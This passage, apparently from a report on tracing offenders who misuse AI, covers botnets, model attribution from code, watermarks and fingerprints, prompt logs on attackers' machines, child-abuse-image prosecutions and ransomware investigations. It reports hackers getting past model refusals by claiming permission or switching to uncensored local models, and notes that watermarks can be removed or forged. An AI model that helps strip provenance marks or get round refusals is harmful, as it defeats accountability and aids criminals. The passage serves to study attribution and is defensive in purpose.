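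In May 2024, Singapore police arrested YunHe Wang, whom US prosecutors accuse of running the 911 S5 service from 2014 to 2022. They allege that Wang leased about 150 servers to manage it and earned about $99 million from sales after 2018. The US Treasury, which imposed sanctions on Wang, said it made the identification partly by reviewing the records of network companies that 911 S5 and two of its VPN programs relied on. The records listed Wang as the subscriber. Investigators could not have found that name on the infected computers, but the service needed servers for eight years, so its operator had to have accounts with companies that provided them.

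The main proxy case of 2026 involved NetNut, a service that rented out household connections and belonged to Alarum Technologies, an Israeli firm listed on the Nasdaq. On 19 June, three security firms reported that NetNut was behind Popa, a botnet of at least two million devices such as smart TVs and streaming boxes. They had linked the software on the devices to NetNut's service. *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the FBI seized hundreds of NetNut's domains about two weeks later.

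In November 2026, Google and its partners dismantled another proxy botnet, which included more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. Krebs (2026) reports in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* that Google concluded their Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, had shipped them with the malware already installed and sold access to criminal affiliates. Several proxy services then resold the connections. An investigator starting from an address in a log could therefore have to trace it through a household, a manufacturer, an affiliate and a reseller to reach the customer who had used it.

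Identifying the customers requires the seller's records. Operation PowerOFF, a long-running international campaign, targets websites that sell attacks on other websites. According to the US Justice Department (2026), police have seized these services' customer databases and arrested administrators. Neither the NetNut nor the Videostrong announcement led to a comparable public list of identified customers, and seizing a domain does not by itself give police the accounts behind it.

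### Sality: a botnet with no command server

Volunteer AI networks without a central server most resemble peer-to-peer botnets, in which the infected machines pass commands to each other. The Sality botnet worked this way from at least 2003. CircleID reports that, by Europol's estimate, Sality gave its operator access to as many as one million machines at its peak.

On 31 August 2026, CrowdStrike, police and other partners cut the remaining machines in the Sality botnet off from the operator. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* counts more than 15,000 of them. The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* describes how the partners used the network's peer-to-peer design to do this. Europol dated the police work behind the operation to 2017, but officials did not name the operator, CyberScoop reports. The Record refers only to suspected Russian operators.

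The case shows that investigators can disrupt a network that has no central server, but nine years of work on this criminal network did not publicly identify an operator. With a conventional botnet, police can use the command server to find an address, a hosting contract and perhaps the operator's logins. In a peer-to-peer network, the operator's commands may arrive through any infected machine, which belongs to another victim.

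### Where the comparison with AI networks breaks down

Most botnet cases identified the people who built or ran a network. Someone who sends a harmful prompt only uses a network, so their closest counterpart is a customer of 911 S5 or NetNut. The developers of Mesh LLM and Petals publish their work openly, so they would be easy to identify, but doing so would not help because they have no part in what a stranger types.

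Police could still ask the developers for help. Block's project runs relays, and the Petals status page collects information about servers. A court could order whoever holds such records to hand them over, without the secrecy and international raids that the Emotet operation needed. A developer could also change later versions of the software. But neither a court order nor a new version could recover prompts that the network never collected.

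Member lists would help more, especially PlanetServe's, which would give police the address of everyone who could have sent a request. The sender would be on that list, whereas a botnet's list of infected machines contains only victims. To identify the sender from a list of 1,000 people, police would still need other evidence, such as a threat that only a few of them had a reason to make.

AI networks also differ from botnets in that their participants are volunteers. Botnet investigators had to take over criminals' servers, but volunteers in an AI network know they are taking part and could hand over any records they had kept. Many would probably be horrified to learn what requests their machine had answered. Others joined because they didn't want anyone to record prompts, so they would have no records to hand over. Proposals to monitor distributed networks try to settle in advance whether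 records are kept.

AI networks would most resemble the botnet cases if they involved payments. PlanetServe gives organisations credit for the machines they contribute but has no system-wide scheme for charging users. Wang and colleagues allow for networks that pay their participants, and warn of a privacy risk: public payment records can permanently link participants, clients, the timing of requests and the amount of work. Such records might help investigators in the same way as the operator's server subscriptions did in the 911 S5 case, if someone could connect an account with a real person.

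When someone misuses an open Ollama server, investigators have no members, developers with records or payments to trace. The server's owner resembles a botnet victim, but the offender can simply connect, without installing malware or running a command server. The server's log, if the owner still has it, would supply one address. If that address belonged to a household whose television was secretly relaying traffic for a proxy service, investigators would have found a second victim, and further progress would depend on whether the service had kept customer records.

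## Open-weight models: evidence in the output and on the user's computer

When someone runs an open-weight model at home, they don't connect to anyone else's machine, whereas the owner of an open Ollama server may have a log of a stranger's use. Investigators have only the output, if it reached anyone, and the computer that produced it. The output can sometimes show which model the offender used. Police can learn much more from the computer, but they have to find it first.

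### Recognising a model by its code

Two models asked for the same program may write working code with different names, layouts and comments. These differences can help investigators identify which model wrote a text. If they have copies of the candidate models, they can run the text through each one and calculate how likely that model was to write it. Otherwise they can train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on many samples from each model.

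Researchers have had good results with code. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Cherif and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained to tell which of five leading models wrote a C program. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues, 2025) extends the work to JavaScript, with 50,000 valid programs from 20 models that were each given 250 programming tasks ten times. *Code Fingerprints* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses answers from DeepSeek, Claude, Qwen and ChatGPT to 2,869 programming puzzles in four programming languages. Its classifier estimates which features a program shares with other models' answers to the same puzzle, removes them, and predicts the model from what remains.

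| Study | Code | Candidate models | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisztray and colleagues | C | 5 | 5.5% |
| Tihanyi and colleagues | JavaScript | 5, all from OpenAI's GPT family | 4.2% |
| Tihanyi and colleagues | JavaScript | 10 | 5.4% |
| Tihanyi and colleagues | JavaScript | 20 | 11.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | Four languages, with comments | 4 | 1.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | Four languages, without comments | 4 | 7.3% |
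| Guo and colleagues | Python without comments, after training on the other three languages | 4 | 30.3% |

A random guess would be wrong 75 per cent of the time with four candidates and 95 per cent with 20, so the classifiers are detecting real differences between models. Comments help a great deal because they are ordinary prose, and each model has its own phrasing. Guo and colleagues also found that programs for harder puzzles were often easier to attribute than those for easy ones, probably because every model solves an easy puzzle in much the same way. A long piece of malware may therefore be easier to trace to a model than a ten-line script.

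Tihanyi and colleagues' classifier remained fairly accurate when software had altered the code. In a quicker version of their 20-model test, it identified the right model for 86 per cent of the original programs, 84 per cent after a tool had shortened names and removed formatting, and 80 per cent after other tools had scrambled the programs and partly restored them. They concluded that the classifier relies more on a program's structure than on its surface. They did not test it against someone deliberately imitating another model's style, which they list as an open risk.

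The bigger weakness for an investigator is that such a classifier always picks one of the models it was trained on, so it will attribute a program written by a 21st model to one of the 20. Both large data sets also came from unmodified models, whereas an offender may be using a modified copy. Code attribution could still help in a case like PromptLock, where the same model writes all the scripts even though they differ on every victim's machine.

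### Why unlimited output may not be enough

Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024), in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, ask whether an investigator who could see any amount of output would always find the right model. They use a test that E. Mark Gold devised in 1967 to study how languages can be learned, and treat a model as the set of all texts it can produce. The investigator sees an endless sequence of texts from one unknown model, in which every text the model can produce appears at least once. After each text, the investigator names a candidate model, and succeeds if every answer after some point is right.

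If there are infinitely many candidate models, the investigator may never identify the source. Suppose one model can write any string of the letter x, and for every number *k* another model can write only strings of up to *k* letters. If the longest string so far has 50 letters, both the 50-letter model and the unlimited one could have written all the text. If the investigator settles on the unlimited model but the 50-letter model is the source, no later text will rule that choice out. An investigator who always names the smallest model that fits will have to keep changing their answer forever if the unlimited model is the source.

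Cebrian and colleagues argue that fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data) creates this kind of ladder, because anyone can make narrower and narrower versions of a model. The investigator can still succeed if the list of candidates is finite and each model can write a different set of texts, because each model then has a finite set of texts that rules out all the narrower candidates.

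Real language models are harder to separate because almost any of them can produce almost any text. They differ in how often they produce it. Cebrian and colleagues show that under Gold's test an investigator can fail even with two models of this kind. Both of their models can write every string of x's, but with different probabilities:

| Text | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 37.5% | 62.5% |
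| xx | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Every longer string | Possible | Possible |

Gold's test allows the texts to arrive in any order. If they arrive from shortest to longest, the sequence is the same for both models.

This result does not rule out attribution from random samples, which Cebrian and colleagues accept could reveal the difference. An investigator who had 100 random outputs and checked whether a single x made up more than half of them would name the wrong model less than 1 per cent of the time. Cebrian and colleagues also write that if attribution fails with unlimited data, it will surely fail in practice. That does not follow here, because their unlimited sequence hides the frequencies that a small random sample would show. The classifiers for code work because they learn such frequencies.

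An investigator's evidence usually falls between these two situations. Offenders choose which outputs to send, so the texts are not a random sample, but few offenders select them to hide the model's typical patterns. Often the investigator has only one short text, which may be too little to tell two similar models apart.

### The growing list of candidates

Cebrian and colleagues also count how many models an investigator might have to consider. They start with a database of 359 models and 112 data sets that developers had released by January 2025, and suppose that someone could fine-tune each open model on any one of the data sets. If there are *C* closed models, *O* open models and *D* data sets, the number of possible variants is

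N = C + O × (1 + D)

For example, if 270 of the 359 models were open, this would give 89 + 270 × 113, or about 30,600. The count grew from around ten in 2019 to more than 30,000 in 2025, doubling about every six months. If people could combine two data sets, there would be about a million variants, doubling about every four months.

Most of these possible variants may never have been made, and an investigator would sensibly start with the popular ones. But the count leaves out any model fine-tuned on private data, so an investigator can never know that a list of candidates is complete.

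An investigator with one text is more likely to be held up by not having the right model on the list than by a lack of computing power. The models in the database had about 22 trillion parameters in total. Cebrian and colleagues estimate that Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, could check a 100,000-token text against all of them in about 1.3 seconds. This assumes one calculation per parameter for each token, which they call highly optimistic. Checking 10,000 such texts a day would take 3.6 hours, and checking everything that Americans generate in a year would take about 200 years.

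### Watermarks and fingerprints

A developer can make attribution easier by planting a mark in advance. In one common design for text watermarks, software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before the model picks each word, and makes the model favour one of the halves. In text without the watermark, about half the words will fall in the favoured halves. The chance that at least 140 of 200 words would do so is less than one in ten million.

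Paraphrasing weakens this evidence. If somebody replaced half the words in that text without regard to the key, about 120 of the 200 would still fall in the favoured halves. About one in 350 unmarked texts would reach that count by chance, so an investigator who checked 10,000 of them would expect nearly 30 false alarms. Bengio and colleagues report that relatively simple processing can remove, degrade or forge watermarks. A forged watermark could lead an investigator to attribute a text to the wrong model.

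Watermarks of this kind also suit hosted models better than open ones. The provider of a hosted model controls the software that picks each word, but the user of an open-weight model runs that software and could use a version that adds no mark. Guo and colleagues similarly note that watermarking code requires access to the process that generates it.

Developers of open models can instead put a mark in the weights. Bengio and colleagues give the simple example of training a model to state its name and version when asked who it is. Less obvious fingerprints rely on questions and answers that only the owner knows. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its marked models kept their fingerprints almost perfectly after further training on either of two public data sets, and that the marks also survived compression of the weights. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes fingerprints that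 someone can check just by questioning the model, which could help a developer who finds a copy running on a public server. But if the model is on an offender's laptop, nobody else can question it until the police have the laptop.

Investigators can recognise some models without a planted mark if they have the file. A common approach gives two models the same inputs and compares the numbers each computes internally. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, found that this can mislead. They compared seven models, none derived from another, and every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80 on a scale where 1 means identical. An earlier method treated models as unrelated only if they scored below 0.5. With that method, one model looked slightly more like an unrelated model (0.685) than like its own instruction-trained version (0.674).

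Tang and colleagues therefore compare models by how much each layer changes the numbers passing through it, how that change differs from one layer to the next, and how far the numbers have moved from their starting values. Their method distinguished related from unrelated models and still recognised a model's descendants after fine-tuning, compression or merging with another model. Police could use it to establish which public model a file on a seized computer came from, even if the owner had renamed and retrained it.

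### From the model to the user

Identifying the model helps investigators most when a company runs it. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in an imitation of President Biden's voice, telling them not to vote in the primary. According to Cebrian and colleagues, outside analysts traced features of the sound to the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. The company declined to comment on the incident, but its customers had accounts, which gave investigators a further lead. The developer of an open-weight model would have no such list of customers, and identifying the model would not identify the user, just as identifying a leaked ransomware builder does not identify the gang that used it.

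Finding the model on a computer can still count as evidence against someone police already suspect. Suppose that 20 people could have sent a threat, that the sender used a particular open model, and that one in ten people like them would have that model anyway. Before a search, each person has a 5 per cent chance of being the sender. If police find the model on one person's computer, that person's chance rises to about 34 per cent, because about two of the 19 others would be expected to have it too. The figure would be lower if the classifier might have named the wrong model.

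An unusual model would be much stronger evidence. If the sender had privately fine-tuned a model and nobody else had a copy, the anonymity set would be one person. But no classifier would have learned to recognise the model, so its output would be harder to attribute. Investigators would probably have to find the computer by other means, then use the model on it to test whether it could have produced the text.

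### Prompt logs on attackers' machines

Evidence on a suspect's or victim's device, known as endpoint evidence, can show what somebody typed and which model they used. In August 2026 Cisco's security research group, Talos, published a study of prompt logs that hackers had left behind. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, explains that programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini store these logs on the user's machine. Talos obtained the logs without seizing any machines, because the hackers had exposed the files online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

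The logs are direct evidence of intent. Talos could see things that a malicious program found on a victim's network would not reveal: hackers' requests for malware, their plans for expanding criminal campaigns, their searches for software vulnerabilities, and their responses to refusals, which were often just claims to have permission. In one log, a model objected to helping someone who ran attacks that flood websites with traffic, but the tools already existed by then.

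Investigators cannot always identify a person from logs. Axios describes one hacker who used an AI tool to scan 9,180 internet-connected machines and stole passwords and source code from 54 systems. Cisco's researchers could tell that the hacker spoke French, and assumed from the work that the hacker was a software developer of novice to intermediate skill. Police would still need a payment, an account or a carelessly revealed personal detail to find the hacker.

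Talos collected logs from programs that mostly work with hosted models, so its findings do not fully apply to models on a user's own machine. When someone uses a hosted model, the log on their computer may be a second copy of what the provider has. Police could ask the provider to trace a distinctive prompt, as in the Maine case. But if a hacker used a stolen company account, as some appeared to, the log on the hacker's machine would be better evidence than the provider's copy.

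When the model runs on the user's own machine, any log there is likely to be the only one. Biasini mentions a hacker who switched from a model that refused a request to an uncensored one, which did the work. If the uncensored model was running on the hacker's computer, the first provider might have a record of the refused request, but only the computer would have a record of the rest. Talos could study only people who had left their files exposed, so its collection does not show how many offenders keep or delete such logs.

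### *United States v. Anderegg*: from Instagram to a laptop

The case of Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, shows how police can find a computer that no AI company has any record of. US prosecutors charged him in May 2024 with using Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image model, to make sexual images of children on his laptop. He has not been convicted, and the account below is the prosecution's, from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Brief in Support of Detention* (2024).

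| Evidence | Where it came from | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Report of images sent to a 15-year-old in October 2023 | Instagram, through the US centre that collects reports of child exploitation | The Instagram account and some of the images |
| Contents of the account | Instagram, under a warrant | The user lived in Wisconsin with a wife and child, and told the teenager that he used Stable Diffusion |
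| Information about the account | Instagram | A link to an internet connection in Anderegg's name at his home |
| Laptop and phones | Search of his home in February 2024 | Links between Anderegg and the Instagram account, the installed model with add-ons, his prompts, and more than 13,000 generated images |

Police got Anderegg's name and address before they had his laptop, by the same methods they would have used for ordinary photographs. As in the Playpen cases, the devices helped show who in the household had used the account. They also supplied evidence that Anderegg had made the images himself. Without the laptop, prosecutors would have had his description of his methods in the messages, but not the model or the prompts.

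About four years earlier, police had found that someone using the same internet connection had tried to download known abuse images through a peer-to-peer network, where users get files from one another and investigators can watch for requests. Police searched the home in 2020, but no charges followed. This kind of monitoring would not detect a person who generates images at home, because that person has no need to request them from anyone.

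Prosecutors wrote that police caught Anderegg only because Instagram had detected and reported messages he sent on a single day. If Instagram had used end-to-end encryption by default, so that only the sender and recipient could read messages, probably only the teenager could have reported them. Prosecutors also expected new restrictions in AI tools to do little about people who run older versions on their own computers.

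The trial court has since dismissed the possession charge, and on 25 August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld that decision. The three appeal judges were unanimous, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally*. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the opinion. The US Supreme Court had held in 1969 that people may possess obscene material in their own homes. In 2002 it had rejected the government's main arguments for banning computer-generated images that involve no real child. Prosecutors conceded that none of the charged images showed a real child.

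Anderegg still faces charges of producing and distributing the images and of sending them to a minor. The laptop remains important because the model and prompts on it bear directly on the production charge. But prosecutors in this case cannot convict him merely for keeping the images at home.

### Operation Cumberland: from one platform to 273 suspects

Modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child abuse, according to Bengio and colleagues. In Operation Cumberland, police found both a maker of such material and his audience through the website where he distributed it. Danish police arrested the maker, a Danish man who was the main suspect, in November 2024. Users made a small online payment and received a password, according to Europol's statement in Good Morning America's *EU launches global sting operation against AI-generated child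 sexual abuse material*.

Police in many countries then acted against the users on 26 February 2025. The Record's *Global crackdown on AI-generated child sexual abuse material leads to 25 arrests* reports 273 identified suspects, 25 arrests, 33 house searches and 173 seized devices. Police had identified far more people than they had searched homes, so most of the names must have come from somewhere other than the suspects' own computers.

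One user, identified only as S.T., was arrested in Bosnia and Herzegovina after police in Banja Luka acted on information from Europol. They connected him with the platform through records of access and of subscription payments made with PayPal, according to the Council of Europe's *Operation “Cumberland”, on AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. It adds that investigators needed legal orders for the subscriber, account and transaction data. Police searched places linked to him and seized further evidence only after connecting him with the platform. Australian police also acted on a tip, from Denmark, about two alleged subscribers. They obtained search warrants and allegedly found abuse material on devices, according to the Syracuse Journal of International Law and Commerce's *Operation Cumberland* (2025).

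None of these steps required knowing which model made the images. The payment and the password identified the users, as sellers' and buyers' records did on dark web drug markets. The law was often a bigger difficulty. The BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse* quotes Europol as calling the investigation "exceptionally challenging" because many countries had no legislation against such images.

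The operation also found far more viewers than makers. The viewers had paid for a password to one man's website, and in its statement, Europol describes only him as having produced the material there. He was exposed because he had a public platform, took payments and dealt with users around the world.

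## What ransomware investigations followed: payments, insiders and seized servers

In Operation Cumberland, payments led police to a website's customers. Payments matter even more in ransomware cases, because the criminals' aim is money. Ransomware gangs use Tor and other people's internet connections, so an attack can often be traced only a step or two back from the victim's computers. Investigators have still identified many gang members, mostly by following ransoms, getting into the gangs' own servers, and reading what insiders and rivals leaked.

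### Why extortion requires contact

Most large ransomware groups divide the work between a supplier, who writes the malware and runs the servers, and affiliates, who break into victims' networks and use the malware for a share of the ransom. LockBit, which started in 2019 and was for a time the world's most active group, worked this way. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian National with Developing and Operating LockBit Ransomware*, its alleged leader recruited affiliates, gave them an online control panel and ran a site for publishing the data of victims who refused to pay. The leader typically took 20 per cent of a ransom and the affiliate kept the rest. Prosecutors allege that victims paid at least $500 million and that the leader received at least $100 million, which fits that split.

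A supplier has to record which affiliate carried out which attack in order to divide the money, and affiliates need accounts to build the malware and talk to victims. One seized server can therefore expose dozens of people whom investigators could not have traced through their own connections.

The attacker also has to give the victim a way to reply, prove that they have the data, agree a price, supply a payment address and often hand over a key that unlocks the files. The victim can keep a copy of all this and give it to the police, even if nobody logged the break-in. A gang that threatens to publish data also has to keep a website online that victims and journalists can reach, which gives police time to look for the server behind it, as they did with Silk Road.

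### Following the ransom: Colonial Pipeline

On 7 May 2021, ransomware from a group called DarkSide led Colonial Pipeline to shut down part of a system that supplied about 45 per cent of the US East Coast's fuel. The company paid about 75 bitcoins the next day and told the FBI. The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency* describes how agents traced the ransom on Bitcoin's public ledger, which records the amount and addresses of every transfer but no names. They followed it through several transfers until 63.7 bitcoins reached one address. The FBI had that address's private key, which works roughly like a password, and seized the money under a court warrant on 7 June.

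According to Paladin Capital Group's *US Authorities Seize the Affiliate’s Share of the DarkSide Ransom* (2021), the cryptocurrency analysis company Elliptic concluded that the 63.7 seized bitcoins were most of the affiliate's share. They were 85 per cent of the ransom, so about 11 bitcoins had gone elsewhere, presumably to the supplier. Colonial had paid about $4.4 million for the whole ransom, but bitcoin's price had since fallen, and the seized bitcoins were worth $2.3 million.

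The FBI recovered money in this case but announced no arrest, and it has not explained how it got the key. In January 2022, Russia's security service arrested members of another ransomware group, REvil. A US official told reporters that one of them was responsible for the Colonial attack, a claim no US court has tested.

To link an address on the ledger to a person, investigators usually need records from a business that identifies its customers, such as an exchange that converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Those records can be wrong in similar ways to an internet company's records of who had a network address. AudiA6, a laundering service that police dismantled in June 2026, used thousands of exchange accounts under stolen or purchased identities, according to FDIC OIG, the inspector general of the US agency that insures bank deposits. An exchange's records for such an account would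 name a victim of identity theft.

Riehle (2026) reports in *Takedown of Major Cryptocurrency Laundering Service “AudiA6”* that police suspect AudiA6 of laundering more than €336 million between 2022 and 2025 for ransomware groups and others. Devices seized from one suspect led police to other people in the operation, and Europol connected the service with more than 15 investigations around the world.

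Methods for grouping addresses that seem to belong to one owner are also open to challenge. In the trial of Roman Sterlingov, whom a US jury convicted in 2024 of running a bitcoin laundering service, the defence objected that nobody had established the error rate of Chainalysis's tracing software. The judge admitted the evidence anyway. The defence could at least examine the ledger itself, because it is public.

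### A Norwegian claim about Monero

Monero is a cryptocurrency whose ledger conceals the sender, the recipient and the amount. On 8 July 2026, Kripos, Norway's national criminal investigation service, announced the arrest of 28 men in seven countries. Kripos suspects them of paying in Monero for access to dark-web forums with child sexual abuse material. NRK's *Kripos* (2026) reports that police traced the currency's use with a method Kripos had developed. A news agency report in Teknisk Ukeblad, *Én nordmann blant 28 pågrepne i internasjonal politiaksjon*, adds that this tracing made it possible to identify the suspects. Investigators also identified two alleged sellers through cryptocurrency tracing, according to *Seven-Country Operation Nets 28 Child Abuse Suspects* (2026) by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists.

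It is unclear how much the police can do, because Kripos hasn't published its method. Clubic's *La police affirme avoir trouvé comment remonter des paiements en Monero* (2026) presents the ability to trace payments as a police claim. Identifying people who paid particular forums doesn't mean police can trace every Monero payment, and outsiders cannot tell whether the method works from the ledger alone or needs other records. The arrests support the claim to some extent, since police could check each match against the suspect's devices, but the announcement does not include the number of wrong matches.

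Finnish police made a similar claim in an extortion case. The suspect had received bitcoin from victims and tried to hide it by using Monero. Protos' *Did law enforcement in Finland crack Monero's privacy technologies?* reports that the police refused to explain how they had traced the money because they wanted to use the method again. Such secrecy may cause trouble in court. In one Playpen case, US prosecutors dropped the charges rather than let the defence examine the FBI's code. If the Norwegian method produced only the lead, and the suspects' devices hold the proof, prosecutors may be able to avoid choosing between revealing the method and dropping the charges.

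### Seven months inside Hive

The FBI got into the Hive ransomware group's network in July 2022 and stayed hidden until January 2023. Hive had attacked more than 1,500 victims since June 2021 and collected over $100 million in its first year. Agents copied the keys that would unlock victims' files and gave more than 300 to victims who were under attack and more than 1,000 to earlier ones, according to Nextgov's *Justice 'Hacked the Hackers' of Hive Ransomware, Stopping $130M in Demands* (2023). *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks on the Disruption of Hive* reports that a Texas school district avoided a $5 million ransom, a Louisiana hospital $3 million and a food company $10 million. In all, victims avoided paying about $130 million.

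Through its access to the gang's systems, the FBI also learned about victims who had not reported the attacks. FBI director Christopher Wray said only about a fifth of Hive's victims had gone to the police.

Hive continued to attack new victims while the FBI was watching, the last of them about two weeks before the operation ended. As with Playpen, investigators learned more by letting a criminal service run, but other people bore some of the risk.

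When the FBI seized Hive's servers in Los Angeles and took over its dark-web sites, it announced no arrests, Engadget noted. Decryption keys and server records had helped victims but had not yet led to suspects police could reach. The money again led to a suspect in December 2023, when French police arrested a Russian man in Paris on suspicion of laundering ransoms paid by Hive's French victims and seized about €570,000 in cryptocurrency.

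### LockBit: a seized control panel and a named leader

In February 2024, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA), the FBI and other forces took over LockBit's servers. OCCRP's *International Operation Targets Notorious LockBit Ransomware Group* reports that the NCA gained control of the system that affiliates used to plan and carry out attacks. Authorities also froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts, and police arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine.

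The NCA counted 194 affiliates in the control panel, of whom 119 had negotiated with victims. Of those, 39 appeared never to have received a ransom. The servers also held data from victims who had paid for its deletion. Prosecutor Philip Sellinger (2024) said police were analysing victim lists and documents that identified affiliates and other members.

On 7 May 2024, US prosecutors charged Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian from Voronezh, as the person behind the name LockBitSupp. They allege that after the takedown he contacted the police and offered to help them in return for the identities of rival gangs, writing, "Give me the names of my enemies." Whoever was using the LockBitSupp account denied being Khoroshev, and no trial has settled the matter.

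The authorities did not publish everything that connected the name to the account. Krebs, the journalist who had investigated Mirai, started from an email address in the US sanctions notice and found that somebody had used it to register a website in Khoroshev's name. He also traced old forum accounts to the same person. These findings support the identification, but Krebs already had Khoroshev's name when he began.

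Stronger evidence came in August 2024, when Israeli police arrested Rostislav Panev, whom US prosecutors accuse of writing code for LockBit. They say Panev's computer held administrator passwords for a store of LockBit's source code, and that Panev received regular payments totaling more than $230,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet belonging to the group's leader. The passwords and the payments came from separate sources, so one mistake would not explain both.

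LockBit kept operating, and in May 2025 an intruder replaced the login page of its affiliate panel with a message from "Prague" and a link to the panel's database. Cisco Talos' *Xoxo to Prague* counts 4,423 messages to and from 208 victims between December 2024 and April 2025, an average of 21 per victim, and nearly 60,000 Bitcoin addresses. TRM Labs' *LockBit Leak Provides Insight into Ransomware-as-a-Service (RaaS) Enterprise* counts nearly 62,400 addresses. With only 208 victims in the messages, most of the addresses may never have received a ransom.

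The database also listed 75 administrators and affiliates with their passwords in plain text. According to teiss' *LockBit ransomware group hit by data breach*, LockBitSupp confirmed that the leak was genuine but said no private keys had leaked. Analysts can search for the listed nicknames elsewhere. A court would probably want more evidence, since the anonymous hacker who published the file could have altered it.

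### Insiders with a grievance

Disputes among criminals who work together for money can also expose them. In February 2022, days after the Conti ransomware group declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, an anonymous account published about 60,000 of the group's internal messages, which revealed its staff's nicknames, wages and working habits. In May 2025, German police named Vitaly Kovalev, a Russian citizen they believe is in Russia, as the group's leader, known in the messages as Stern.

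In March 2024, an affiliate of the ransomware group BlackCat complained on a criminal forum that the group's leaders had kept all of a $22 million ransom from Change Healthcare, a US payments company. The affiliate also posted the Bitcoin address involved, so analysts could see the payment on the public ledger weeks before Change Healthcare's parent company confirmed that it had paid.

### Arrests in 2026: KillSec and the 8-Digits Team

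On 1 October 2026, Spanish police announced that they had arrested a 16-year-old in Alicante as the suspected main operator of KillSec, a group that stole data, mostly from poorly secured cloud storage, and threatened to publish it. The teenager is a Romanian national, according to The Straits Times' *Spanish police arrest 16-year old leader of hacker group in Europe-wide probe* (2026). According to Reddick's *Police disrupt KillSec ransomware, arrest suspected teenage leader* (2026), authorities hold KillSec responsible for almost 1,000 attacks since 2024, at least half of them successful. Police in several countries had been investigating the group since early 2025.

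*16-year-old suspected leader of KillSec ransomware group arrested* (Markovic, 2026) reports that investigators assigned suspects to the roles of administrator, developer, negotiator and affiliate, although the group's members used aliases and encrypted messaging. Investigators made three arrests, searched eight houses, seized five servers and secured at least 110 terabytes of stolen data. They were still tracing the proceeds when they announced the arrests. They have not published what first led them to the teenager, so the case is better evidence that police can dismantle such a group than of how they did it.

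In November, Italy extradited Roman Khlynovskiy, a Kazakh national, to the United States. In *Alleged Member of “8-Digits Team” Ransomware Group Extradited from Italy* (2026), the US Department of Justice accuses him of belonging to a team that used the INC and Lynx ransomware against schools and hospitals and demanded more than $500 million. The group boasted of having over 70 million health records. Such boasts pressure victims, but they also give prosecutors a statement linking the group to the theft.

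### When anyone can use the code

Analysts could once learn a lot from the malware itself because each group kept its code private. This changed for two groups when their tools became public. In September 2021, someone claiming to be a member of the Babuk group posted its source code on a Russian-language forum. A year later, a disgruntled developer apparently leaked LockBit's builder, a program that produces a ready-to-use copy of the ransomware with the attacker's own ransom note and settings.

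Other criminals soon began using leaked ransomware tools. By 2023, SentinelLABS had found Babuk code in ten ransomware families that targeted a common type of business server. That year, Kaspersky, a Russian security company, examined 396 LockBit samples and found that the leaked builder had produced 312 of them. The code in those files was not enough to determine whether a LockBit affiliate or an outsider had made them.

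Leaked ransomware tools are the closest parallel to open-weight models, which anyone can also copy. But a leaked builder puts the offender's ransom note and contact details into every copy of the ransomware it makes, while a model's output need not contain anything about its user.

Analysts examined the parts of an attack that a copied tool does not supply. Kaspersky described an attack with the leaked LockBit builder in which the ransom note included a price and directed the victim to an email address and a messaging service. LockBit sent its victims to its own negotiation site, so the note suggested that somebody else was behind the attack.

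An invented example shows how much the contact details in a ransom note add to the evidence from the code. Suppose LockBit's affiliates carry out 60 of every 100 attacks with this builder and outsiders carry out 40. The code alone then gives a 60 per cent chance that LockBit is responsible. Suppose also that 95 per cent of the affiliates' notes lead to LockBit's own site but only 2 per cent of the outsiders' notes do, because outsiders who used that site would be sending their victims to LockBit to pay. A note that leads there raises the chance to 57 / (57 + 0.8), or about 99 per cent.

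| Evidence | Value once the code is public | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Malware code | Low | Anyone may have a copy |
| Contact details in the ransom note | High | Impostors can copy a gang's name, though seldom its payment channel |
| Listing on a gang's leak site | Fairly high | Gangs repeat other gangs' claims |
| Payment address | High if it connects to earlier ransoms | Laundering, or wrongly grouped addresses |
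| Methods used during the break-in | Moderate | Affiliates change suppliers and take their habits along |

LockBit's spokesperson at first denied responsibility for the January 2023 attack on Royal Mail and blamed someone with the group's leaked builder. But the ransom notes linked to LockBit's own negotiation site, and the group later admitted that one of its affiliates had carried out the attack. The leak gave the gang a plausible excuse, which is what Paras Jha had hoped to get by publishing Mirai.

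Analysts have also misattributed attacks by relying on shared code. In August 2018, the security company Check Point reported that a new ransomware, Ryuk, closely resembled an older one called Hermes, which researchers had connected with North Korean hackers. Check Point acknowledged that someone else might have obtained the code, but when Ryuk disrupted US newspapers that December, press reports linked the attack to North Korea. In January 2019, several security companies concluded that Russian-speaking criminals were more likely to be responsible. Hermes had been on sale on a criminal forum since 2017, so anyone with a few hundred dollars could have bought it.

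Names can mislead in the same way. In 2025 a group advertised "Babuk Locker 2.0", and the security company Rapid7 found that the program was LockBit's ransomware under another name. Many of the victims the group listed had already appeared on other gangs' sites. An analyst who relied on the name or the code would have suspected the wrong group, either Babuk or LockBit.

### Suspects out of reach and gangs under new names

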